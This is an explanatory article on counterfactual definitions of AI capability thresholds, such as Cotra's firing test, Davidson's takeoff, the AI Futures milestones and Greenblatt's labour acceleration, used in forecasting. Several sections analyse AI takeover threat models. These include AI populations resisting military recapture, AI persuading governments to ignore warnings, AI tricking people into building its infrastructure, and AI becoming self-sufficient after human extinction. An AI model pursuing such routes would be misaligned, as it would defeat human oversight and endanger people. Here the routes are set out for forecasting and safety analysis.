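# Counterfactual definitions of AI capability thresholds and their use in policy

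## What is a counterfactual capability threshold?

A counterfactual capability threshold is a level of AI ability defined by what an AI system would do in a hypothetical situation. Forecasters use such thresholds to specify what they are predicting, and AI companies and lawmakers use similar wording to decide when a safety rule takes effect.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, published an example of a counterfactual threshold. She counts AI research and development as more or less fully automated if firing all the technical staff at the leading AI company would slow its progress on the relevant benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) by less than 25%. She gave this a 10% chance of being true on December 31, 2026. She thought that with the AI of January 2026, progress would "basically grind to a halt" without those staff.

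The firing is a thought experiment that no company is likely to try. It is useful because people and AI systems work on the same projects, so their combined output does not show how much the AI could do alone.

Cotra's definition, like every other of this type, has five parts. The AI is whatever the leading company has on the date in question, which may be thousands of systems working together. The counterfactual condition, the "if" part, is the firing of the researchers. The outcome is the rate of progress on benchmarks, and the cut-off is a slowdown of 25%, a figure Cotra calls "pretty arbitrary". The fifth part is the background assumptions, meaning everything that stays fixed while one imagines the firing. Most of them are unwritten. Presumably the company keeps its chips and money, and its rivals do not hire the dismissed researchers. The definition also does not specify how long after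 the firing to measure progress, which could change whether the threshold is met. Later in 2026, in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expected AI agents left to run the research alone to get stuck "within weeks". If so, the slowdown might be small after three days but complete after a year.

In general form, a system S passes the threshold if

P(outcome | S, C, B) ≥ p

P is a probability, and the vertical bar means "given". S is the AI system, C is the counterfactual condition, and B is the background assumptions. The lowercase p is the lowest probability that counts as high enough. Cotra's 25% is part of the outcome ("progress slows by less than 25%"). She doesn't specify p, so readers have to choose it. A reader who thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would cope without its staff should conclude that the AI passes if p is 0.5 and fails if p is 0.9.

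In ordinary probability, the bar, read as "given C", means "on learning that C is true". Someone who learned that a leading AI company had dismissed its whole technical staff would reasonably infer that its AI could already do the work, or that the company was bankrupt. The test should exclude both inferences. To apply it, one has to take the company as it is, suppose that it dismisses the staff for no reason, and work out what would happen next.

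Precise definitions are useful for forecasting. Cotra thinks a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast for people who expect powerful AI within a few years.

### Ability, deployment, impact and power

Counterfactual thresholds are mostly attempts to isolate an AI system's ability from its deployment and impact, on the view that deployment and impact depend on too many other things. A system may have the ability to do the work of a country's accountants even though no firm has deployed it. If firms do adopt it, its impact is the effect on prices, jobs and output.

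Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) propose the principle "Focus on Potential, not Deployment" in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper on levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as a human at most tasks). If AGI means AI that has replaced a certain share of workers, nobody can declare it until many employers, regulators and courts have acted. Defining it as AI that could replace those workers removes these legal and social hurdles. Morris and colleagues still require a system to demonstrate that it can perform the tasks in a test. Many counterfactual thresholds don't require even this, because nobody can set up the hypothetical condition they depend on.

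Power over others is different again, because it depends on what the others have. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The owner would have the same abilities but face stronger opposition.

### Takeoff and its fixed points

Most of these definitions come from the study of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. AI Impacts, a research group, describes takeoff loosely as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. The speed of takeoff matters because it determines how long governments and companies would have to react. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the vocabulary, defined speed by how long takeoff lasts. A fast takeoff lasts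 minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

Analysts have disagreed about when AI takeoff starts and when it ends. Matthew Barnett compiled *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* in 2020 because people who argued for "slow" or "fast" takeoff turned out to mean quite different things when he pressed them for specifics. Bostrom measures takeoff from roughly human-level AI to strong superintelligence, by which he meant an intellect vastly greater than that of all living people combined. Other authors use a lower standard for superintelligence, AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Cotra, in a 2026 essay for Planned Obsolescence, calls both "AGI" and "superintelligence" "very slippery" terms because it is hard to say how far above human level a system has to be without naming feats it should achieve.

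AGI, the starting point, is no easier to define. Cotra began the year by rebutting the commentator Dean Ball in Planned Obsolescence. Ball had claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." That definition has no "if" part and doesn't specify which year's work counts or at what price the AI must do it, so two informed people could disagree about whether the same model meets it. The disagreement also affects views of takeoff, the stretch from AGI to superintelligence. Cotra suspects that many people who expect AGI within a year or two have a mild version in mind, which makes takeoff look longer than it would from a stricter starting point.

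### Four kinds of condition

Forecasters build their "if" clauses in four main ways.

One way to define a counterfactual threshold is to imagine a future AI system in today's economy and compare it with present staff. This is how to read the Automated Coder (AI that could replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project) and Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI (AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks). Using today's world keeps the baseline fixed, since the coders of 2030 will themselves rely on AI.

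Cotra's firing test removes the humans. Self-sufficient AI is the extreme case, in which the AI systems and their infrastructure would have to keep maintaining and copying themselves indefinitely if every human died.

A definition may also suppose that no one else has powerful AI. For example, takeover-capable AI can be defined as AI that would, under this assumption, give itself or its holder a substantial chance of seizing control of the world. Whether a system qualifies then does not depend on how far behind its competitors are.

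The remaining counterfactual assumption is that the AI faces no political or legal resistance, so no ban, strike or cautious manager keeps it from doing work it could do.

One definition can combine several of these, and some forecasters deliberately include opposition. Cotra's January list also contains "unrecoverable loss of control", which she gave a 0.5% chance of happening by the end of 2026. It requires a population of AI systems to run outside anyone's control and withstand even highly coordinated efforts by the US military to destroy or recapture it. A system could meet a takeover threshold that assumes no rivals without meeting this one.

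### From world domination to "readily"

Bostrom's 2014 book contains an early and influential definition of this type. It defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Implicitly, the holder would dominate the world if it tried. Unlike many later authors, Bostrom left his assumptions about rivals and their resistance unstated, which makes the definition hard to apply even to the past.

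In *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group discussion led by Katja Grace (2014), one participant proposed the Manhattan Project as a test case, suggesting that the United States could perhaps have dominated the world if it had attacked Soviet cities with its first few atomic bombs and quickly built more. Another participant doubted this because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Grace added that any small group inside the United States would have found it hard to take over that way. The three could agree on what the bomb did to a city and still disagree about whether it conferred the advantage, because they differed about how the Soviet Union would have responded and who counted as holding the advantage.

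In the same thread, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano discussed a team with a billion-dollar budget. He noted that even a 10,000-fold rise in productivity would leave it with a modest fraction of world output. But he accepted that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise.

The concept is still heavily used. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) places it at the centre of the "dominance doctrine", the belief that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming military and economic dominance over everyone else.

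Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, defined transformative AI as software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Growth in world output rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850, so she translated "as profound" into a tenfold acceleration. From a present rate of 2–3%, this means 20–30% a year. The definition is counterfactual because it assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, she likewise spoke of systems "capable of causing" the acceleration. Her condition ignores resistance and delays in adoption but still takes prices into account, so an AI does not count as useful for work that is worth less than the AI costs to run.

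In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Tom Davidson uses two thresholds to define AI takeoff. It begins once AI could "readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends once it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to do the necessary engineering and rearrange their workflows, and that they could finish within one year if they made it a priority. "Automate" also requires enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as it takes to replace every human now doing the task.

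Davidson admits that the starting point of 20% of cognitive work is fairly arbitrary. A one-off success such as self-driving cars might meet a 5% threshold, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the world. 20% of cognitive work is worth roughly $10 trillion a year, since about half of the $100 trillion world economy is spent on labour.

Davidson's best guess was a median of three years to go from AI that can automate 20% of the tasks in the economy to AI that can automate 100%. His estimate rises to five years if only tasks in software and hardware research count, because he expects AI to have automated much of AI research before it can automate a fifth of the wider economy. Neither figure contradicts Bostrom's categories, since Davidson's takeoff ends at human-level AI, about where Bostrom's starts. Davidson guessed that going from there to superintelligence would take less than a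 year.

### Definitions by observed outcome

The alternative is to define a threshold by events that actually happen, rather than by what would happen under a hypothetical condition. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within a single year. A fast takeoff is one in which that does not happen. Barnett points out a third possibility, which he calls "no takeoff", in which output never doubles within a year.

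Christiano's doubling in four years is equivalent to about 19% growth a year, almost exactly the rate at which Cotra's transformative AI begins. The two definitions give different results when people choose not to deploy a system. If every large economy banned a system that could have brought 25% growth, Cotra's threshold would have been crossed, but Christiano's doubling would not have started. A major advantage of Christiano's definition is that statisticians can check whether it has been met. Davidson considered using growth rates in his own report and agreed that they are easy to measure, but objected that AI capabilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks limited or delayed the effect on GDP.

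Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster behind the AI 2027 scenario, raises the more worrying objection that a takeover could come before GDP accelerates. He focuses on the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Faster growth and a point of no return would both result from AI capabilities, but perhaps from different ones, and each after its own delay. Anyone who uses GDP as a proxy for the point of no return has to show that the two sets of capabilities arrive together and that the delays match.

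Kokotajlo describes several ways AI could gain political power before it speeds up economic growth. Faster growth across the whole economy requires AI that is cheaper than human workers, and years of building factories. Well before that, a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run could be the power behind a political faction. It might only need to persuade governments to keep ignoring the people who warn about it, without winning a war. As a historical example, he notes that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans by 1700, but growth in world output did not really pick up until around 1850.

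The analogy is loose, and Kokotajlo warns against relying on it. But the argument requires only that a mismatch be possible. Even Davidson, who expects AI to be capable of most cognitive work before it could disempower humanity, put about 15% on AI becoming able to disempower humanity while adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy. The objection also applies to definitions other than Christiano's. Cotra's "wherever profitable" removes the delay in adoption, which is why Kokotajlo prefers her threshold to waiting for output to double, but it doesn't address the difference in skills. A threshold based on growth would miss an AI that was superb at politics and cyberattack but mediocre at running factories.

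Cotra has since suggested a measure more closely tied to power. It is the number of years of progress, at the old human pace, that fields such as batteries, materials and robotics make in each calendar year once AI does all the intellectual work. She argues that if a six-month lead in AI became a lead of centuries in weapons, the leader would probably have a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo now dates takeoff from the full automation of AI research and development. His median estimate for that is the end of 2028, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

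## How do definitions place a future AI in today's world?

The *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), by Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, forecasts when AI will automate AI research. It mostly drops the term AGI and instead defines five milestones along the way, each of which places a future AI in the present day with limited resources.

| Milestone | What the AI would have to do | What it could use |
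|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Do all the coding at a leading AI project, at least as productively as human coders with no AI | 5% of the project's compute (computing power) |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Choose and interpret experiments as well as a staff of researchers who were all as good as the best one; also qualify as an AC | 1% of the project's compute, plus the 5% for coding |
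| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Beat the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median; also qualify as an AC | The same as a SAR |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US | A large tech company's resources and three months to prepare; half of US AI compute to do any 10% of the jobs |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Automate 95% of remote jobs, and beat the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median professional | A large tech company's resources and three months to prepare |

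### Coding and research

The Automated Coder test compares two imaginary versions of the same project, one with AI coders and no human coders, and the other with human coders and no AI. The AI passes if the first version progresses at least as fast as the second, a level of automation also called parity. In the real project, people and AI write code together, so firing the human coders could slow it down even after the AI had passed.

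The human team works without AI so that the standard stays fixed. Setting the comparison in the present day also fixes the size of the job. By the time an Automated Coder exists, the leading project may have far more code to maintain and many more experiments to run.

The 5% limit rules out an AI that can replace a project's coders only by using too much of the project's compute. The project also needs that compute to train models and run experiments. If replacing the coders took half of it, too little would be left to run the code the AI wrote.

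The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a shorter version, in which a company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This version is easier to remember, but a company's preference could also depend on salaries or on who would be left to check the code.

The model also tracks "research taste", which means skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. An Automated Coder only has to match the project's existing coders, but a Superhuman AI Researcher has to meet a higher standard by matching a staff of copies of the best researcher. This is presumably because the milestone is supposed to make all human researchers obsolete, and an AI with average taste would still leave work for the best ones. The Superhuman AI Researcher's budget is smaller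 than the Automated Coder's because projects currently spend less human labour on choosing experiments than on coding.

Both milestones are weaker than the ones the group used in April 2025. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder". To meet that definition, the company must be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. For a company with 200 engineers, that means 6,000 agents doing the work of 180,000 copies of its best engineer. An Automated Coder at the same company would have to do the work of the 200 engineers.

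The older definition therefore mixed skill with speed and cost. Lifland guessed that an AI already able to do the work at human speed and cost would need about seven more months of progress at the 2024 rate to meet the two 30-fold conditions (median; 80% interval: one month to four years).

The extra coding might also have made little difference. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) guessed in *Takeoff Forecast* that a superhuman coder would speed up coding about 100-fold but progress in AI software only about fivefold, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next. An AI could fall well short of 30 times 30 and still remove most of the delay that coding causes.

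### Twice the gap

To say that one gap in skill is twice another, one needs a unit of skill. The AI Futures Project uses standard deviations, a measure of how spread out a population is. One first finds the percentile that the AI would occupy among human researchers. Then one looks up how many standard deviations above the median that percentile lies on a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If s is the result, an AI is a Superintelligent AI Researcher once

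s(AI) − s(top human) = 2 × [s(top human) − s(median human)]

Suppose the top researcher is at the 99.9th percentile, the best of 1,000, which is 3.09 standard deviations above the median. Twice the gap between the top and median researchers is 6.18. Adding that to the top researcher's 3.09 puts the AI 9.27 standard deviations above the median, three times as far as the top researcher.

On a normal distribution, about one person in 10^20 is at least 9.27 standard deviations above the median, but only around 10^11 people have ever lived. In any real group of researchers, an AI slightly better than the best human would have the same percentile as one that was vastly better, because both would rank first. The definition therefore assumes an unlimited supply of researchers from the same process that produced the real ones, for example from parallel Earths. If each Earth had one leading AI project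 with 1,000 researchers, finding one person as good as the AI would take about 10^17 Earths.

The required level of skill depends heavily on who counts as the top researcher. If the imaginary company has 100 researchers instead of 1,000, the best of them is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the AI at 6.98, a level that about one person in 700 billion would reach. That level is over a hundred million times more common than the one required with 1,000 researchers.

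The model also has to convert rarity into better research. It assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.09 standard deviations above the median, has 3.7 times the median researcher's research taste, and that taste keeps multiplying at the same rate with each further standard deviation. A researcher three times as far out, at about nine standard deviations, would have 3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7, or about 51 times the median taste. In the forum discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a reader who had gone through the model with its authors had "no idea" whether someone nine standard deviations out would have ideas 50 times better.

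One author answered with a survey of 12 people. Their estimates implied that taste rises about as fast per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. The author warned against putting much weight on such a small survey. The survey also covers only the human range, and two thirds of the distance to a Superintelligent AI Researcher lies beyond that range. The model makes the gains shrink as taste approaches an assumed limit, but nobody has data on where that limit is.

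In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland had measured the gap by the value of a researcher's labour, on a logarithmic scale. If the best researcher's work is worth 3.7 times the median researcher's, the AI's work must be worth 3.7 × 3.7, or about 14, times the best researcher's. This is again 51 times the median. The two methods agree here only because the model assumes a constant multiplier per standard deviation, the assumption the reader questioned.

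### Remote jobs in today's economy

TED-AI and ASI concern the whole economy, so they need different conditions. Counting only remote jobs excludes physical work, which avoids the question of how good robots are. The 95% cut-off presumably allows for a few jobs that are hard to automate for unusual reasons.

The three months of preparation give an AI time to learn what people pick up on the job. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had proposed an earlier version of TED-AI without this allowance. One reader pointed out that engineers deep in the chip supply chain know a great deal about their own operations, so an AI might be able to replace them after a month of learning with their help, but not on its first day. Under a strict definition, a few such jobs could delay the milestone until long after AI had overtaken people at everything important. Greenblatt agreed that his definition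 didn't settle this, and said he now disregards narrow, job-specific experience. Davidson's "readily" solves the same problem by allowing a year, which the reader thought too long for milestones that might be only months apart.

A large tech company's resources let the AI pay for the data, software and training that a new job requires. Without those resources, it might fail for lack of money.

Under the compute condition, the AI must be able to do any 10% of the jobs at once on half of the country's AI compute. It doesn't have to do all 95% at once, since the country may not have enough chips to run that many copies. The condition excludes a system that could do every job in principle but needed a whole data centre to replace one accountant. If the US had 40 million remote jobs, the AI would have to be able to do any 4 million of them at once, including the 4 million that took the most compute.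 It could meet this condition and still leave most remote workers in their jobs.

The AI Futures Project attaches no date to "present day" in these definitions. That matters most for TED-AI, because the stock of AI chips keeps growing. An AI will pass the test more easily if someone applies it a few years later, with that year's chips, than if they use the chips of December 2025.

For ASI, the AI must also exceed the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the "median professional". Taken literally, this would set a different standard in every profession. The best person in a profession of 100 is 2.33 standard deviations above the median, and the best in a profession of a million is 4.75 above. An ASI would have to be 6.98 standard deviations above the median in the first profession and 14.26 in the second, only because the second has more people. Selectivity also matters.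 In a profession that admits only very able people, the median may be close to the best, so an ASI might have to exceed the best human by only a small margin.

The definition therefore replaces the actual median professional with an imaginary one, the median of everyone who took the SATs, the American college entrance tests, if they had all been professionally trained for the task. Every profession then draws on the same population. This adds a second counterfactual inside the first, because nobody will ever train all those people as tax lawyers. In their model, the forecasters derive general ability from ability at AI research instead of estimating it job by job, and they call this conversion "very rough".

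### Greenblatt's labour acceleration

All five milestones describe an AI that could do the work alone. For the period before that, Greenblatt's *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (2024) measures how much AI helps the people who still do it. An AI accelerates AI research labour by Y times if it helps an AI company make more powerful AI as much as having its employees run Y times faster would. Greenblatt calls an AI a "3x AI" if it is as useful as tripling the employees' speed.

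He picks out four levels:

- **3x AI** feels about as smart as a fairly junior engineer, but is much faster and more knowledgeable, and sometimes does really stupid things.
- **10x AI** feels like a median engineer at a top AI company.
- **TEDAI**, his spelling of TED-AI, makes human cognitive labour obsolete.
- **Very generally superhuman AI** is far beyond people at nearly everything, and Greenblatt doubts that anyone can say much about it.

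The descriptions are his guesses about what each level would look like, and only the multiplier defines the first two levels. He later wished he had included full automation of AI research, which he would probably put below TEDAI. An AI could automate that research and have weaknesses, in vision for example, that would disqualify it as a TEDAI.

Greenblatt measures labour because the effect on overall progress also depends on things that have little to do with the AI. He assumes that two fifths of AI progress comes from software and that AI speeds up only this part. If t is the share of the gain that companies lose because they are short of compute for experiments, then

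overall speed-up = 3/5 + 2/5 × [1 + (Y − 1) × (1 − t)]

A 3x AI would speed up overall progress 1.8 times if t were 0, 1.6 times if t were 25% (his best guess), and 1.4 times if t were 50%. He guesses that a 10x AI would speed it up about 3.2 times. People who disagree about t can still agree that they are talking about a 3x AI.

Under the definition, the employees in the comparison have access only to AI that was publicly available in January 2023, a couple of months after ChatGPT came out. Greenblatt uses the same date for TEDAI, since comparing an AI with experts who hand most of their work to AI would amount to comparing it with itself. A fixed date also avoids comparisons with future people whose abilities are hard to imagine.

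The company may spend as much on running AI for its staff as on their salaries. A limit is needed because a model can often solve harder problems if it runs for longer. One reader noted that an AI might manage a task only with an "obscene amount" of computing, and without a budget it would be unclear whether that counts.

The company also gets a reasonable time, such as six months, to fit the AI into its work and use it widely. This keeps slow adoption from making a capable AI look weak. During those months the company can't fine-tune the model further or find better ways to draw out its abilities, so any gain has to come from people learning to use the AI they were given.

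### Prices that depend on the AI

Greenblatt originally required a TEDAI to be twice as fast as top experts and half as expensive. He dropped the second condition when he realised that such an AI would change both prices. If an expert costs $100 an hour and an equally good AI costs $40, employers switch to the AI, which raises the price of computing and lowers the expert's pay. Once the AI costs $70 and the expert $75, the AI no longer meets the condition, although it's as capable as before. Employers keep switching until the two cost nearly the same, except where they want someone they can trust or wages are slow to fall.

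The revised condition is that the AI's cost must be within a factor of five of the expert's. A change in prices is much less likely to affect whether an AI meets this condition, but the condition fits badly with the claim that human cognitive labour is obsolete because, as a reader pointed out, people could still find work at any task where they were five times cheaper. Greenblatt also mentions keeping the requirement that AI be half the price, but extrapolating wages and compute prices from earlier trends, as though AI had no effect on them. That would preserve the original meaning, but would require estimating prices in a hypothetical economy.

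The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the problem by setting budgets in compute, since 5% of a project's chips is the same number of chips whatever they cost. Greenblatt's labour measure still depends on prices, because its budget equals total salaries. If wages fell and computing became more expensive, the budget would buy less AI, and the same model would seem to accelerate research less.

### When nobody can work without AI

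A reader of Greenblatt's *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* raised a more basic objection. AI companies use existing models to train new ones, particularly to generate data and grade answers for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The reader asked whether a company whose staff worked at twice the normal speed, but couldn't use earlier AI in this way, could build an equally good model on the same budget.

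The reader wasn't sure, and thought that the current way of training reasoning models might not work at all without other AI. The company would then have to find another method, which might be much worse, and doubling the speed of its staff might not make up for that. If it didn't, the model that helped to train the first reasoning models would already have been more than a 2x AI by Greenblatt's definition, which clearly isn't what he had in mind. If no increase in speed could make up for the loss, Y would be undefined.

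Kokotajlo and Lifland face the same difficulty with their "progress multiplier". It is the number of weeks a company would need, without any AI from after 2024, to match the software progress it makes in one week with that AI. If some of that progress is impossible without the newer AI, no number of weeks would be enough.

Greenblatt narrowed the definition in reply, saying he meant only the acceleration of work that employees would otherwise do, or typically do. Staff would not have graded millions of answers by hand during training, so most of that grading doesn't count. He admitted that this makes the definition less precise, because someone has to decide what employees would otherwise have done. He also suggested an even narrower measure covering only research engineering, which researchers could in principle test with trials that compare engineers' productivity with and without AI.

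The reader then found a counterexample to the narrower definition. Suppose an AI is mediocre at the tasks people usually do and speeds them up less than twofold, but is extremely good at mass-producing the practice tasks on which companies train new models. If these practice tasks were valuable enough to set off an intelligence explosion, the AI would still be rated below 2x under this definition. The reader thought this unlikely in the near future and was willing to accept the narrower definition for now.

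The discussion also produced a fix, which counts an AI as 2x if it doubles the speed of ordinary work or if AI progress as a whole is more than 1.5 times faster. This would cover the counter-example, but it reintroduces overall progress as a measure, which Greenblatt had left out because it depends on so much besides the AI.

The Automated Coder test covers only coding. People wrote all the code at AI companies until a few years ago, so it is at least possible to imagine them doing it again, and the comparison with human coders makes sense even if training depends on AI. But the counter-example applies here too, because an AI that still needed human help with some of the coding would fail the test, however much it accelerated AI research in other ways.

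## How do definitions measure AI by removing the humans?

Another way to define a threshold is to measure how much output would remain without people. The Automated Coder test does this for coding by comparing two projects, one of which has no human coders. Writing in Planned Obsolescence in 2026, Cotra extended the idea to any sector of the economy, with three levels of automation that she calls adequacy, parity and supremacy.

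She starts by observing that removing the humans from a major sector would always have cut its output by 100%. Farms have far more machinery than they had in the year 1000, but if nobody could do farm work, the tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle and people would starve, just as they would have then.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Let Y(H, A) be a sector's output when humans (H) and AI (A) both work in it. Then Y(0, A) is its output without the humans, and Y(H, 0) is its output without the AI. Cotra defines her levels in words, which translate as follows:

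- Adequacy: Y(0, A) > 0. The AI can produce something on its own, however little.
- Parity: Y(0, A) ≥ Y(H, 0). Removing the AI would cost at least as much output as removing the humans.
- Supremacy: Y(0, A) > Y(H, A). Removing the humans would raise output.

Her test for full automation of AI research, in which firing the technical staff slows progress by at most 25%, becomes

Y(0, A) ≥ 0.75 × Y(H, A)

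Suppose that humans and AI together produce 100 units, and that humans alone would produce 40. As the AI improves, it passes the levels in this order:

| Output of AI alone | Change in output if the humans leave | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −95% | Adequacy |
| 40 | −60% | Parity |
| 75 | −25% | "Full automation" |
| 105 | +5% | Supremacy |

Removing the AI would reduce output by 60% in every row. In the top row, removing the humans would reduce it by 95%. These two losses add up to more than 100% because humans and AI are complements, meaning each makes the other more productive. An AI can therefore be extremely valuable to a sector and still produce very little there without humans.

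The table keeps joint output at 100 for simplicity. In practice, a better AI would also raise the mixed team's output, which is the baseline for the 25% test. If joint output had risen to 200 by the time the AI alone could produce 75, removing the humans would reduce output by 62.5%. The AI would be well past parity but far from full automation.

Supremacy makes sense only if keeping the humans costs something, since otherwise they could do nothing and let the AI work. In Cotra's chess example, someone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would now use computers alone. A person with a computer's help can still draw against another computer, but only by deferring to the machine on every move, so the person adds expense without improving the play. Y must therefore mean output for a given budget, or output minus the cost of the humans.

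### When the order changes

Cotra describes her 25% test as "somewhat better than parity", which is true in the table but not in general. Suppose joint output is again 100, but humans alone could produce 90 and the AI alone 80. Removing the humans would cut output by 20%, so the sector counts as fully automated. But removing the AI would cut output by only 10%, so the sector has not reached parity. Passing the 25% test guarantees parity only if humans alone would produce no more than 75% of joint output.

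AI research could end up in this position if a shortage of computing power limited experiments. Any competent team, human or AI, might then run most of the worthwhile experiments, and having both would add little.

Parity can also be a very low bar. Cotra thinks farm yields would fall by well over 90% if people had to give up their machines and farm like medieval peasants. If all farm machinery counts as A, robots that could bring in a tenth of today's harvest by themselves would have reached parity, yet most people would starve. Similarly, programmers who have spent years supervising AI agents might be slow at writing code by hand, which would lower Y(H, 0) and bring parity closer without any improvement in the AI.

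The Automated Coder milestone, as the AI Futures Project worded it in 2026, is parity applied to coding. A company's output would be Y(0, A) if it laid off its software engineers and Y(H, 0) if it stopped using AI for software engineering. If the company would rather lay off the engineers, and salaries don't decide the choice, Y(0, A) must be larger. A company that would produce 90 without the AI and 80 without the engineers would rather give up the AI, so it would not have an Automated Coder, even though its coding would pass a 25% test.

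A reader of the 2026 update asked whether AI might make software development 10 or 100 times faster before any company could do without its engineers. The definitions allow this. Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work, is Y(H, A) divided by Y(H, 0). If joint output is 100 and humans alone would produce 10, the uplift is tenfold. But if the AI gets stuck without human help, its output alone, Y(0, A), is zero, and the sector hasn't even reached adequacy.

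### Cotra's order of events

Cotra expects two sectors, AI research and AI production, to set the pace for all the others. AI production includes the chips, the factories that make them, the equipment in those factories, the power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI.

She doubted that the AI agents of 2026 were adequate at AI research but wasn't sure, because tens of thousands of them, writing "huge piles of horrendous slop code", might advance the field a bit over several years. As with the firing test, whether they count as adequate depends on how long one is prepared to wait.

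Her best guess was that AI research would reach adequacy within a couple of years and parity a couple of years after that. At parity, the field would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands, so she expected supremacy within one more year, or about five years in all. She thought the resulting AI would learn new skills from far less data than current systems need, including how to operate robots, mines and chip factories. Automating AI production would then mostly require installing the AI in enough places and building enough robots.

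Supremacy in AI production would cover nearly every physical task, because making AI draws on so many industries. Humans would be "worse than useless" at any physical goal that an alien observer could check, such as mining some ore or launching something into space. Such goals exclude services that people value because a person provides them.

### If every human died

If a company fired its researchers, people in the rest of the economy would still make the chips and keep the power on. The definition of self-sufficient AI, a milestone Cotra proposed in January 2026, removes those people too. The AIs would have to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human being "suddenly dropped dead".

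The AIs would first need robots to maintain and eventually replace power plants, electrical grids and data centres, since these break down. For a while they could make more copies of themselves without more hardware, by training smaller versions or making their code more efficient. Once those gains ran out, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and build data centres to hold the chips and new power plants to run them.

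To keep going "indefinitely", the AIs would also have to find substitutes when a fuel or raw material ran short, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would take science well beyond what humans know. She also expects such a population to train much more capable AI, but leaves that out of the definition to keep it minimal.

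The milestone is harder to reach than adequacy in AI production, which requires only some output. If chips lasted five years on average, a population running on a million chips would need 200,000 new ones a year to stay the same size. AIs that could make only 50,000 a year would be adequate at producing chips, but their numbers would eventually shrink.

### Why deployment counts

Unlike most counterfactual thresholds, self-sufficiency depends on how widely people use the AI as well as on what it can do, so the same model could be self-sufficient in one economy and not in another. Suppose an AI could run every stage of its own production, but people still built and maintained the power plants because nobody had handed that work to the AI. If those people died, the AI might not be able to build and install enough robots before the grid failed.

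Cotra calls this dependence "a feature rather than a bug". She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate their work as soon as AI can do it, because automated production would be cheaper and faster. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay widespread adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years. The industry sells little directly to consumers in regulated markets, its managers like new technology, and AI companies could take over suppliers that were slow to automate. By then, the industry would also have automated much of its work with earlier AI. Anyone who expects a much longer delay disagrees with her about the future of AI, and she wants the forecast to show that disagreement.

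The drawback is that a single date now combines a forecast about ability with one about investment, so two people who give the same date may disagree about both.

She also considered a more direct target, whether "AI systems could take over the world if they were working together", but found it confusing, partly because it is unclear what counts as a takeover. Self-sufficiency is easier to define and is still closely tied to the danger that most concerns her, because an AI population that killed every human before it was self-sufficient would die too. Asking how a hostile AI would become self-sufficient also suggests what to look for in the near term, because even a weak system that tried to take over would have to take steps toward self-sufficiency.

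The connection holds only for takeovers that end in extinction. Cotra accepts that AI systems might control the world while relying on people for important physical work, or might trick or force people into building what they need. She therefore says safety measures should not wait until AI is obviously self-sufficient.

### Buterin's version

Cotra notes that her milestone resembles a definition of AGI by Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In a December 2024 post on X, which ChainCatcher's *Vitalik* reproduces, Buterin defined AGI as AI powerful enough to carry on civilisation by itself if it were loaded into robot bodies and all humans suddenly disappeared. He admitted this would be very hard to measure. He wanted to mark the change from a tool that constantly depends on human input to a self-sufficient form of life.

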